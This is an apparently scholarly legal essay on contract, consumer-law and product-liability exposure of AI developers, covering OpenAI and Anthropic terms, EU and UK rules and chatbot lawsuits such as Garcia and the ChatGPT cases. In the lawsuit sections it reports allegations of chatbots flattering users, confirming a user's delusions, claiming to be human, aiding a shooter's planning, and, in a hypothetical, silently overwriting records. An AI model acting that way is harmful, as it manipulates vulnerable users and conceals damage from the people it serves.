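The only promise of quality in the four documents is in OpenAI's business agreement, which warrants that the services will conform "in all material respects with the Documentation". This is an express warranty, but its value depends on what OpenAI chose to put in the documentation. Anthropic warrants little beyond its authority to sign. Neither company promises uptime in these terms. Cloud providers often sell business customers an uptime commitment separately, with credits if they miss it, but that commitment doesn't cover whether the system's responses are correct.

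Both companies do accept one large risk by indemnifying business customers against claims that the service infringes someone's intellectual property, which means they defend the customer and pay the damages. Neither offers anything comparable for wrong answers. OpenAI also requires business customers to indemnify it against third-party claims related to "Customer Content", a term that appears to include the model's answers as well as the user's questions. If the injured employee sued OpenAI over the painkiller dose, OpenAI could try to recover the cost from her employer.

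Newer clauses in OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make users responsible for what agents do on their behalf and for reviewing those actions. In another, OpenAI states that it does not intend people to use its services to diagnose or treat illness, although it sells a version called ChatGPT for Healthcare. OpenAI is trying to define by contract what its services must be fit for, but a court following *Denny* would also consider how it markets them.

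The arbitration clauses may matter as much as the caps. Arbitrators rarely publish their decisions, and class action waivers prevent customers with small losses from sharing the cost of a lawsuit. This may help explain why American courts have said so little about warranties for generative AI.

### Should courts enforce these forms?

Fortnow and Kim think courts should not let the seller's terms take that promise away. They describe "the contracts trap," in which companies release a product before legislators have dealt with it, then write their own rules into terms that almost nobody reads. In one study they cite, more than 95% of participants did not read the contract. Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, came with at least three overlapping sets of terms. They also argue that the same disclaimer does more harm in a chatbot's terms than in a spreadsheet's. Google disclaims the accuracy of Google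 Sheets, but Sheets rarely miscalculates, so the clause seldom matters. When they were writing in 2023, ChatGPT made significant errors, and OpenAI acknowledged this in its terms.

They propose treating terms of service as company policies and enforcing only the parts that set out the licence and permitted use. Amazon could still require customers to use Alexa's software on Alexa devices, but it could not rely on its cap. They would also apply product liability law to all AI systems, and Article 2 to AI services by analogy where appropriate.

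The case for enforcing the terms is strongest when the buyer is a business. A developer may charge two firms the same subscription without knowing that one uses the assistant to write menus and the other to keep accounts worth millions. If the developer had to cover every loss, it would raise prices for both, and the firm writing menus would pay for the other's risks. The firm with the valuable accounts knows what it could lose and can keep backups, buy insurance, have someone check the work or pay more for better terms.

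This assumes that buyers can get better terms. A large bank can negotiate, but a firm of ten people must accept the standard form, and OpenAI and Anthropic set the same liability cap for business customers. Even so, Fortnow and Kim's proposal to discard the forms altogether seems too broad. Their evidence that people don't read terms is mostly about consumers, and the proposal would also undo bargains that businesses understood.

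The American Law Institute sought a middle position for software. *Software Contracting* (O'Rourke, 2007) presented a draft of its principles, which covered access to remote software as well as copies and described the existing law as a "legal vacuum". The final version, published in 2010, lets sellers disclaim the usual implied warranties, but not a promise that software sold for money has no material hidden defects that the seller knows about. That promise would have helped the construction company in *Mortenson*. For AI, it would encourage developers to publish the failures they find in testing, since a disclosed defect isn't hidden. But the principles don't bind courts, and they have had little influence so far.

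### The promise that EU consumers keep

EU legislation protects consumers from terms that would take the promise away, without a court having to intervene. The Digital Content Directive (2019/770), which member states have applied since January 2022, covers both digital content and digital services, so it doesn't matter whether a chatbot counts as goods. It also covers people who provide personal data instead of money, unless the company uses the data only to provide the service or meet legal duties. It therefore probably covers a free chatbot that trains on its users' conversations.

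The directive sets two standards of conformity. Under the subjective standard, which comes from the contract, the product must match its description and suit any particular purpose that the consumer made known before the contract and the company accepted. The American warranty of fitness doesn't require the seller to accept the purpose.

The objective standard applies whatever the contract provides. The product must be fit for the purposes for which products of the same type "would normally be used". It must have the qualities and performance that are normal for that type and that a consumer may reasonably expect, given the company's advertising. It must also match any trial version or preview, so a demo has more legal weight than it does in America.

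A product sold by subscription must remain in conformity for the whole subscription, and the company must supply the necessary updates, including security updates. An update that makes an assistant worse at an ordinary task could therefore be a breach. If a fault appears during the subscription, the company must prove that the product was in conformity. This is a large advantage for consumers because they have no access to the model or its records.

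A company can depart from the objective standard only if it specifically tells the consumer that a particular characteristic falls short, and the consumer expressly and separately accepts this. A line in the terms is not enough. According to the directive's recitals, the consumer could accept by ticking a box or pressing a button. Any other term that removes these rights does not bind the consumer.

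The developers have adjusted their contracts accordingly. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* contain no "as is" clause. OpenAI promises to use "reasonable skill and care", acknowledges the EU's legal guarantee and accepts that consumers can bring disputes in their local courts. An addendum restores the liability cap and California law for business users.

The directive's remedies are modest, though. The consumer can ask the company to fix the problem. If that fails, the consumer can get a price reduction or, unless the fault is minor, end the contract and get money back. The directive leaves compensation for other losses to national law.

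### British consumers

Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015 gives similar rights over digital content supplied for a price, and a trader can't exclude them. The content must be of satisfactory quality, fit for any particular purpose the consumer made known, and as described. Satisfactory quality can include safety and fitness for all the usual purposes of that kind of content. If a fault appears within six months, the law presumes it was there at the time of supply. Someone who uses a free chatbot has less protection than in the EU, because providing data doesn't normally count as paying a price.

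Developers have not agreed on whether a chatbot is digital content or a service under British law. OpenAI's phrase "reasonable skill and care" comes from the law of services, where the customer must show carelessness. The British edition of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), since replaced, recognised paying subscribers' rights to "satisfactory quality", a term from the law of digital content. It also included an "as is" clause and a liability cap of at least £100, but made both subject to the subscriber's legal rights.

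The act gives consumers a good argument that every answer from a chatbot app must meet the test of satisfactory quality. Section 39 covers digital content that comes with a continuing facility for receiving content from the consumer and sending content back, and it applies the quality rules to what the trader sends on each occasion. Parliament probably had online games in mind, but the section also fairly describes a chatbot app.

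### "Normally used", and a notice about mistakes

Under the directive, a chatbot's normal use depends on how people use products of that type, even if the developer would prefer to limit it to "drafting and conversation". The best evidence would be the developer's own usage records. As with merchantability in America, health questions could count as a normal use even if the terms discourage them. A rare use, such as calculating the load on a bridge, would be covered only if the consumer had raised it beforehand.

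Fitness for a use must mean performing about as well as a reasonable consumer would expect from a product of that type and price, since no chatbot would meet a standard of never making mistakes. Most chatbots display a notice that they can make mistakes, and developers will argue that this notice lowers what a reasonable consumer would expect.

In the EU, a notice that an AI system "can make mistakes" does not validly depart from the objective standard, because it names no particular characteristic and the consumer never accepts it separately. In Britain, a trader is not responsible for a fault that it specifically drew to the consumer's attention before the contract, but "can make mistakes" hardly identifies a specific fault.

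The notice could still matter as evidence of what consumers reasonably expect. Most people now know that chatbots sometimes invent a date or a quotation, and a court would probably tolerate such errors. It's much less clear that people expect an assistant to overwrite correct records without telling them. Advertising also weakens the notice, because a company that promotes its product as a reliable bookkeeper can't expect a line of grey text under the chat box to protect it much.

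### The British business buyer

A British firm can't use the Consumer Rights Act. In business deals, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 lets a seller use its standard terms to limit its liability for breach only if the limit is reasonable. Courts consider each side's bargaining strength, whether the customer could have gone elsewhere and whether the seller could insure. No term or notice can exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence.

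In *St Albans City and District Council v International Computers* (1996), a supplier's program overstated the number of local taxpayers, so the council set its tax too low and lost more than £1 million. The contract capped damages at £100,000, but the courts refused to enforce the cap, partly because the supplier had £50 million of insurance and a much stronger bargaining position. In *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), the Court of Appeal enforced the supplier's limits on liability against an experienced company that had negotiated the contract.

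British lawyers also disagree about whether software is goods. If it is, the Sale of Goods Act 1979 implies terms of satisfactory quality and fitness for purpose, while a supplier of services normally owes only reasonable care. One of the judges in *St Albans* thought a disk was goods but a program alone was not, though he would have implied a term of fitness anyway. In *Software Incubator v Computer Associates* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that software delivered electronically under a perpetual licence could be goods. However, the court was interpreting rules about sales agents, and a chatbot subscription isn't perpetual.

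The firm may never get to argue these questions. Anthropic's commercial terms require British business customers to arbitrate in Dublin under Irish law, and OpenAI's addendum sends business users of its individual plans to California. The 1977 act overrides a choice of foreign law if the seller imposed it mainly to evade the act, but a developer that chooses its home law can give a reason other than evasion.

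### The accounts again

Suppose the firm pays $30 a month for each of ten employees, and the accountant charges $20,000 to rebuild the books. In America the firm would have to overcome the "as is" clause, probably in front of an arbitrator. Even if it won completely, the cap would limit its recovery to $3,600, a year's fees. It might recover less from Anthropic, whose terms exclude lost data and the cost of substitute services, because those exclusions could cover much of the accountant's bill. The firm's best chance of recovering more is evidence of gross negligence under OpenAI's agreement, or of wilful injury under California law.

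In Britain, if English law applied, the firm could argue that it had no power to negotiate and that every serious alternative had a similar cap. The developer would point to the low price and ask why the firm had no backup. The firm would have a reasonable chance of success. In the EU, the directive protects only consumers, although member states may extend it to small businesses, so the firm would depend on national law, again assuming the contract didn't specify a different law.

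Suppose a retired teacher pays $20 a month and the assistant ruins her household accounts in the same way. In America, OpenAI's terms limit her to $240, and she may get nothing because they also exclude lost data. In the EU, she can demand that the developer put things right, and the developer has to prove that its product was in conformity. If it can't repair the damage, she can get back part of her subscription, but whether she can recover the accountant's fee depends on her country's law of damages. She is better off in Britain, where she can claim damages for unsatisfactory digital content. Section 46 of the Consumer Rights Act separately covers digital content, even if it was free, that damages a consumer's other files, provided that reasonable care would have prevented that kind of damage.

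## Is a general-purpose AI system a product?

The employee who took too much of the painkiller has no contract with the developer, so her claim would be in tort. If the assistant is a product, she can rely on strict liability. If it is a service, or if a court thinks her complaint is really about bad information, she will normally have to prove that the developer was careless. American judges drew these distinctions in cases about maps and books long before chatbots existed.

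### The chart and the mushroom book

Jeppesen sold charts that pilots follow when they land on instruments, and it faced product liability claims after several crashes. In *Aetna Casualty v. Jeppesen* (1981), a federal appeals court agreed that a chart for Las Vegas was defective even though all its figures were correct, because two of its drawings seemed to share a scale when one covered three miles and the other fifteen. In *Saloomey v. Jeppesen* (1983), a chart wrongly showed a full instrument landing system at a small airport in West Virginia. Another appeals court held that the chart was a product because Jeppesen mass-produced its charts and did not tailor them to individual customers.

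*Brocklesby v. United States* (1985) went further by holding Jeppesen liable for a chart that accurately reproduced a faulty landing procedure the government had designed for an airport in Alaska. Jeppesen was liable because it had turned the government's text into a chart of its own and sold it. An AI developer that blames a false answer on its training data would have to explain why it should be treated differently from Jeppesen.

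Books got different treatment in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people had picked and eaten wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and both needed liver transplants. The appeals court that had decided *Aetna* and *Brocklesby* rejected their claim against the publisher. It separated the book as an object, which is a product, from the ideas in it, which are not. It feared that strict liability for ideas would frighten people out of publishing them. The court kept its chart decisions by comparing a chart to a compass, a technical tool that people use to get a result, whereas it considered a book about how to use a compass to be expression.

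The distinction is not very convincing to the person in hospital, who relied on the mushroom book much as a pilot relies on a chart, but it has lasted. The court also said that software that fails to produce the result its maker designed it to produce might be a product, and lawyers now quote this remark in AI cases. The remark fits a navigation program well, but a chatbot has no single result that its developer designed it to produce, so applying the remark to one requires first deciding what the system is for.

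Section 19 of the American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, count as products when their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property. Services do not count. The institute largely left the courts to decide whether software is a product.

A general-purpose AI system has features from both sides of this line. The model is mass-produced, like Jeppesen's charts, and people operate it like an instrument, but its output is usually prose written for one person on one occasion.

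### From risk scores to endless feeds

In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), the first prominent case about an algorithm, a federal appeals court held that the Public Safety Assessment was not a product under New Jersey law. New Jersey judges used this nine-factor formula to help decide which defendants to release before trial. June Rodgers sued the foundation behind it after a man whom a court had released allegedly killed her son. The appeals court found that the formula was neither tangible nor sold commercially, and thought that strict liability for guidance and recommendations would raise serious free speech problems. Developers can cite this decision, but it is non-precedential and the foundation had no paying customers.

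In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), by contrast, an appeals court let a lawsuit over an app's design proceed. Snapchat offered a filter that displayed a user's speed on a photo or video. Three young men died in a high-speed crash, and the parents of two of them alleged that the filter encouraged reckless driving. Snap relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 statute that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post. The court rejected that defense because the parents were suing Snap over its own design. The parents claimed negligence, however, so the court did not have to decide whether an app is a product for strict liability.

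Trial courts have disagreed about whether apps are products. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), an injured man claimed that Lyft's ride-hailing app had distracted a driver, and a Florida court held that the app was a product. In *Argast v. Uber Technologies* (2023), a California judge tentatively let a similar claim go forward because alleging that Uber's app was a product was enough at that stage.

The disagreement became clear in late 2023, when two California judges ruled a month apart on nearly the same allegations. Young people and their families were suing the companies behind Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, claiming that the platforms had addicted young users and damaged their mental health.

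In the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl held that the platforms were not products, partly because they were neither tangible nor much like tangible things. She also found it more natural to see the companies' dealings with users as a continuing course of conduct. And she thought a court would struggle to weigh a platform's risks against its benefits, because it is hard to define what functions a social media site needs. This last reason applies even more strongly to a general-purpose AI system. But Kuhl let the negligence claims continue, and held that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment barred them.

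In *In re Social Media Adolescent Addiction/Personal Injury Products Liability Litigation*, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California examined the alleged defects one at a time instead of deciding whether a whole platform was a product. She criticised both sides for their "all or nothing" approach. For each defect, she asked whether it resembled a feature of a physical object or was closer to ideas and content. Weak parental controls, weak age checks and obstacles to deleting an account could support a product claim. The plaintiffs alleged that deleting a Facebook or Instagram account required pressing about seven buttons and waiting 30 days. Section 230 blocked the claims about endless feeds and recommendation algorithms, because those features are ways of publishing other people's posts.

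Her method suits a system with many uses because a court doesn't have to classify the whole system. It also means a plaintiff can have a product claim about one feature of an app but not about another.

The first of the Los Angeles cases to reach a jury ended in March 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman, had started using YouTube and Instagram as a young child. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. The jury found that Meta, which owns Instagram, and YouTube had been negligent in designing or operating their platforms and had failed to warn of the danger. It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70% of each. Both companies disputed the verdict, and Google, which owns YouTube, said it would appeal. In August Meta reached what Bernard and Hendrix call a landmark settlement of claims similar to those that eight states have since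 brought against OpenAI.

The plaintiff won that verdict without strict liability, in a court that had already held that the platforms were not products. She had to prove carelessness, and internal company documents helped her do it. A plaintiff with a single injury and no such documents would have a harder time. The judge also told the jurors to disregard the content of the posts and videos the plaintiff had seen, which still left them a good deal of the platforms' design to consider. A jury told to disregard everything a chatbot wrote would have little else to consider.

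### What the Florida court decided about Character A.I.

The leading decision on a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Character A.I. is an app where people talk to chatbots that play characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, became deeply attached to characters based on *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of them. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, its founders and Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of her claims, including one that treated Google as the maker of a component.

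At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether they could support a claim. Conway started with the 1965 Restatement, which Florida follows. It lists examples of products, such as a car, a water heater and a chair, but does not define the term. Florida's Supreme Court therefore considers the purpose of strict liability and what other states have done before extending it to something new. Conway found that courts generally do not treat ideas, images or words as products, but disagree about whether online platforms are products. She then followed the reasoning of the Lyft case, in which the plaintiff had complained about the app itself, not any idea it conveyed.

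Garcia's complaint made both kinds of allegation. Some concerned content, such as sexual conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide. Others concerned design: the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent material. Conway held that Character A.I. was a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app".

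She linked the two kinds of allegation through causation, reasoning that even if the conversations were what finally harmed Sewell, they were possible only because of the alleged design defects. This reasoning helps the plaintiff, who may rely on harm that came through words as long as the complaint is about a design choice that allowed those words.

Her list of design choices is also not fully separate from the chatbot's words. An age check doesn't affect what the chatbot writes, but the mannerisms are part of the text. According to the complaint, they included a stutter to convey nervousness and filler such as "Uhm" and "Heh". A setting that excludes indecent material also controls which sentences a user sees.

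The free speech ruling was narrower than many reports suggested. Character Technologies argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbots' output. Conway allowed the company to assert its users' rights, much as the U.S. Supreme Court once let a beer vendor challenge a law on behalf of young male customers. But her test was whether the output expresses anything, and she found that the company had relied on comparisons with video games and social media without explaining why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) are speech.

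Conway took guidance from Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media moderation. Barrett suggested that if an algorithm simply carries out a human decision to exclude certain views, that decision is expressive. It's less clear that anyone has made such a decision if a company tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and relies on the tool to determine which posts qualify. Conway thought Character A.I.'s output looked more like the second situation. She concluded only that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", so the company could raise the argument again once there was evidence.

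Conway treated the app as a product for some claims and postponed the constitutional question. The Tech Justice Law Project, one of the organisations behind the lawsuit, overstated the decision when it announced that Character.AI's language model is a product and that the First Amendment does not apply.

The decision doesn't bind any other court. In July 2025 Conway refused to let the defendants appeal early (George Mason University, 2026). In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so neither a jury nor a higher court will test Conway's reasoning in that case.

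### Where the ChatGPT cases stand

OpenAI is now the main defendant in this area, and it has chosen to fight over whether ChatGPT is a product at all.

The largest group of cases is in San Francisco County Superior Court, where Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated twelve lawsuits in February 2026 as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), JCCP 5431. Many concern suicides. The lawyers who asked for coordination allege that ChatGPT fostered dependency through features such as memory of intimate details, flattery and human-like displays of empathy. OpenAI supported the request. Matthew Raine, who is suing over the death of his son Adam, opposed it, as did First County Bank, which represents the estate of a woman whose son killed her.

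Coordination puts one judge in charge of shared questions, which should prevent contradictory rulings. Murphy's order paused the cases until that judge was in place and did not rule on the merits of the claims. The name "Product Liability Cases" does not mean the court has found ChatGPT to be a product. According to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), OpenAI describes ChatGPT in its filings in the proceeding as a "software based service". Bernard and Hendrix report that the Tech Justice Law Project and its partners filed four more suits in October 2026 and expected them to join the proceeding.

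Emily Lyons, who administers Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate, filed a related federal case, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, over his death. Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, after months of conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his delusions. First County Bank's state lawsuit is about Adams's death. OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause *Lyons* because the state case was so similar. Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, noting that a design could contribute to one death without contributing to the other, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.

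Hagens Berman, the law firm that represents Lyons, accurately lists this on its website as a denied motion to dismiss, but the motion was about which court should hear the dispute. Seeborg remarked that federal courts often handle product liability questions about new technology, but he did not decide that this was one.

OpenAI has raised the issue most directly in Florida, where victims of the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University are suing it. State authorities disclosed that ChatGPT had given the gunman information about weapons and about when and where to find the most people. Vandana Joshi, whose husband was one of the two people killed, sued first. OpenAI denied any wrongdoing, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. In July 2026, the *Elizabeth Mall complaint* (2026) described ChatGPT as "a product that actively assisted and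 encouraged" the attack. Another survivor, Reese Gourley, sued in August, according to Cross's *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (2026).

OpenAI has asked the federal court to dismiss three of these suits. It argues that ChatGPT is not a product, "much less a defective one", and that a chatbot isn't liable when someone uses accurate facts to commit a crime, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Joshi has replied that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

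These suits are in a different federal district from *Garcia*, so the judge doesn't have to follow Conway's ruling, though Florida's earlier cases on products will be just as relevant. The facts are also less favourable to the plaintiffs on this issue than in *Garcia*. Garcia could point to missing age checks and to characters that insisted they were human. The most obvious complaint here is that ChatGPT answered questions, which makes the claims more like those over the mushroom book.

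### Whose words are they?

The argument for treating a chatbot as a product rests mostly on the purposes of strict liability. The developer sells one model to millions of people, profits from it and can test it, while users cannot inspect it. The developer is also better placed to spread the cost of injuries by raising its price slightly. All of this was true of the Shopsmith that injured William Greenman, and none of it depends on whether the thing sold is tangible.

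Developers reply that they run a service, in which every customer gets different answers. But the answers all come from one model, and the firm could argue under Article 2 that nobody at the developer exercises judgment for the customer. That matters in tort too, because the court in *Saloomey* distinguished Jeppesen's charts from professional services on the ground that Jeppesen did not tailor them. The objection about information is stronger, because courts have refused strict liability for words in books, games and films for reasons unrelated to the physical medium.

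Section 230 is likely to help developers less than it helped social media companies. It prevents a court from treating a service as the publisher of information from "another information content provider", which the statute defines as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating the information. Users write the posts that Facebook displays, but a developer's own system composes a chatbot's answers. A developer could argue that the system only rearranges what other people wrote. That might succeed where a chatbot quotes a web page word for word, but it seems a weak argument where the chatbot gives a painkiller dose that appears in no source. *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* also considers the defence unlikely to succeed in the San Francisco cases.

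The more a developer insists that output is its own expression, protected by the First Amendment, the harder it becomes to describe that output as someone else's information under Section 230. Goldman, a law professor who criticised the decision, observes in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that Character Technologies avoided this difficulty by relying on its users' right to listen. He thinks the company gave up some of its best arguments by doing so, but he also thinks Conway was plainly wrong to doubt that the output is speech. In his view, words strung together are speech by definition, and the sensible question is who is speaking.

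He is probably right that courts will eventually treat much chatbot output as some kind of speech. People use these systems to read about politics and religion, and it would be strange if a state could ban a chatbot's essay on tax policy just because no person wrote it. But that wouldn't decide the injury cases. Mary Anne Franks, another law professor, said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* that speech does not automatically get constitutional protection, and noted that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide. Patients also sue doctors over careless advice, even though that advice consists of words.

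Another expert in the same article worried about juries imposing liability for the behaviour of a tiny fraction of the audience. This objection is serious for a film or a novel, which must be the same for everyone, but weaker for a chatbot, which can respond differently to a user who appears to be in danger.

### When the harmful thing is the text

Goldman also rejects the distinction between an app and the ideas in it. He argues that the distinction fails because design is part of a developer's expression, and nobody can discuss a defect in an app without discussing what the app does. He added that the lack of age checks cannot be a defect, because the First Amendment prevented governments from requiring them online. That argument is weaker now, because in June 2025, a month after the decision, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites. That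 ruling concerned sexual material, so it doesn't settle the matter for chatbots.

The rest of his objection is strong when the alleged defect is in an answer. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* covers a suit over inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, which the pastor alleges led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. The same conversation could give rise to a complaint about information (that the advice was false) or about design (that OpenAI built a system that gives medical advice in a pastoral tone without sending people to a doctor).

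Images raise the same difficulty. The National Law Review's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) describes *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings*, in which a woman alleges that a chatbot altered photographs of her into sexually explicit pictures at users' request. She pleads strict liability for defects in design and manufacture, and the injury she alleges is the chatbot's output itself.

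A competent lawyer can restate almost any complaint about an answer as a complaint about a missing safeguard. The employee would plead that the developer released an assistant that gives doses without checking them against the drug's label, rather than that the figure was wrong. If courts accept this kind of claim, the exception for ideas will cover almost nothing. If courts reject it, developers will avoid strict liability for answering questions, which is most of what their systems do.

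A court could keep a version of the split by asking what the developer would have to change. An age check, a limit on how long the system encourages someone to keep talking, or a program that compares doses with an official list would leave users free to read any opinion they like. Claims that the developer should have added such safeguards resemble claims about machinery, even though the dose check affects the text. Claims that would require the developer to suppress a viewpoint or make a fictional villain less persuasive belong with the book cases. The employee's claim would fall on the product side, since nobody has much interest in receiving an incorrect number. A companion chatbot's affection would be harder to classify, because some users want it and it may harm others.

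The distinction matters less for systems that take actions. When the assistant overwrote the firm's invoices, it was not conveying an idea, and a court could treat the failure much like a fault in an accounting program. In tort, the firm would struggle with the economic loss rule.

Negligence is still available to judges who dislike strict liability for words, as the Los Angeles jury demonstrated. *Winter* rejected negligence too, because a publisher has no duty to check an author's facts, but a developer can't point to a separate author. To prove negligence, the employee would have to find out what the developer knew about wrong doses and what it did in response. She might well succeed, though at much greater expense than proving that the number was wrong.

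### A bill to settle the question

Congress could end part of this argument by statute. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products. The bill defines AI systems broadly, as the National Law Review notes, and would let people sue developers for defective design, failure to warn and breach of express warranty. Deployers could also be liable, for instance if they misuse a system and someone is hurt. Individuals, groups of claimants, state attorneys general and the U.S. Attorney General could bring cases in federal court.

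Under the act, the employee would not have to argue that software is tangible enough to count as a product. The sponsors also proposed to stop companies from using their terms to escape this liability. But Congress can't remove constitutional protection by calling something a product, so developers would still raise a First Amendment defense whenever the alleged defect was in what a chatbot wrote. Courts would also have to decide when a system with so many uses is defective, which is the harder part of a product claim.

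The senators' bill went to the Judiciary Committee and had not become law by early December 2026. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

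## When is the design of a many-purpose model defective?

If a court treats the office assistant as a product, the employee who took too much of the painkiller must show that the assistant was defective. Every subscriber got the same model, so her natural claim is that the design was at fault. American courts use two main tests for such claims, both of which judges developed for machines. The test that is harder to apply to a general-purpose AI system involves weighing a product's risks against its benefits.

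### A loader and a Camaro

A product is defective under the consumer-expectations test if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, usually in comparison with a safer feasible design.

Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a plaintiff in California can use either test. Barker was filling in for the regular operator of a high-lift loader on a sloping building site when his load of lumber shifted. He jumped off, and falling lumber hit him. He argued that the loader should have had stabilising legs and a seat belt, among other things. The trial judge told the jurors to consider whether the loader was unreasonably dangerous for its intended use, and they found for the manufacturer.

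The Supreme Court of California overturned the verdict. It held that a plaintiff can win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. The plaintiff can also win by showing that the design caused the injury, unless the manufacturer proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In weighing them, the jury may consider how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had for the product and its users. This burden on the manufacturer is unusual and would help someone suing an AI developer, because the developer holds nearly all the evidence.

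In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a Camaro's wheel broke loose in a collision and smashed the floor into the driver's feet. The court held that jurors may rely on consumer expectations only if everyday experience of the product lets them judge its safety. Drivers know that a car should not explode at a stoplight, but they don't know how a wheel assembly should behave in a particular crash.

A court could judge a chatbot's design either by what ordinary users expect or by weighing its risks and benefits. Jurors don't need an engineer to explain that an assistant should not recommend a toxic dose. But it is widely known that chatbots make mistakes, and they change so often that users may not have settled expectations about them. A judge who expects the trial to depend on how the model was trained would probably tell the jury to weigh risks and benefits.

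Section 2(b) of the American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement is harder on plaintiffs because it normally requires them to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. The official comments say plaintiffs don't have to build a prototype. The comments also leave open a rare exception for designs so dangerous and of so little use that no seller should offer them.

Where the plaintiff sues can therefore matter a lot. Pennsylvania, like California, allows either test. Florida's Supreme Court rejected the 1998 approach in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) and kept consumer expectations. Texas, Louisiana and Wisconsin require proof of an alternative design by statute, and Iowa's Supreme Court has adopted section 2(b). The Texas statute also requires that the alternative not substantially impair "the product's utility", which could greatly help the seller of a product with thousands of uses.

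### Uses the maker did not intend

Part of the trial judge's mistake in *Barker* was using the words "intended use". Under either test, a court has to decide whether the manufacturer could reasonably have foreseen the use that led to the injury. It doesn't need a complete list of the product's purposes, which makes "fit for what?" easier to answer in defect law than in warranty law.

Car crash cases established that a manufacturer's duty of care in design covers the foreseeable results of using a product as well as its intended purpose. In *Evans v. General Motors* (1966), a federal appeals court held that a car's intended purpose does not include collisions, so its maker had no duty to design for them. Another appeals court disagreed in *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), where a head-on crash had driven the steering mechanism of a Chevrolet Corvair into the driver's head. Its reasoning,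 which became the general rule, was that crashes are a foreseeable result of driving even though nobody buys a car to crash it, so the manufacturer must take reasonable care to limit the injuries.

The same reasoning covers some misuse. In *Perkins v. Wilkinson Sword* (1998), Ohio's Supreme Court allowed a design claim over a disposable lighter that lacked a child-resistant mechanism, although the manufacturer intended it for adults. But under the Restatement's comments, sellers need not guard against every conceivable abuse.

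AI developers can see more of how people use their products than a lighter company can, because many of them keep usage records. A use that appears in thousands of conversations is plainly foreseeable. According to TechSpot, OpenAI has nevertheless attributed the death of Adam Raine, a California teenager, partly to his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT, and noted that its terms prohibit asking for advice about suicide. The terms may help OpenAI argue that Adam shared the blame, which can reduce damages in California, but they weaken its claim that the use was unforeseeable, because companies rarely ban uses they haven't anticipated.

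OpenAI has a better argument in the lawsuits over the shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned. A court could accept that and still find it foreseeable that some users would seek help with violence.

### Which benefits count?

The harder problem is deciding which benefits to weigh against the risk. People use the office assistant to draft letters, fix spreadsheets and translate contracts. Those uses have value, but it isn't obvious that any of it should count when the injury came from the assistant's answer to a question about a painkiller.

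A developer would want a court to consider all of a model's uses when deciding whether its design is defective. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) notes that developers may make a similar argument in copyright cases, because the U.S. Supreme Court, in a case about video recorders, protected sellers of products with substantial lawful uses. Product liability has no equivalent rule, so a car with many safe uses can still have a defective fuel tank.

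Still, some cases support looking beyond the use that caused the injury. In *Hagans v. Oliver Machinery* (1978), a worker hurt his hand on a table saw after someone had removed the blade guard, and he argued that the guard should have been permanent. A federal appeals court applying Texas law overturned the verdict in his favor because a fixed guard would have kept the saw from making several common kinds of cut. Similarly, the jury in *Denny* could count the Ford Bronco's off-road benefits, although the accident happened in ordinary driving.

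Practical reasons also favor counting benefits widely. All of a model's uses depend on the same adjustable numbers, so retraining it to be more careful about medicines may also change how it answers a vet or a crime novelist. Jurors see the injured person in court but not the people who would be worse off under the safer design. If jurors ignored those people, developers might withdraw from medicine and law, where mistakes can do serious harm but help is valuable.

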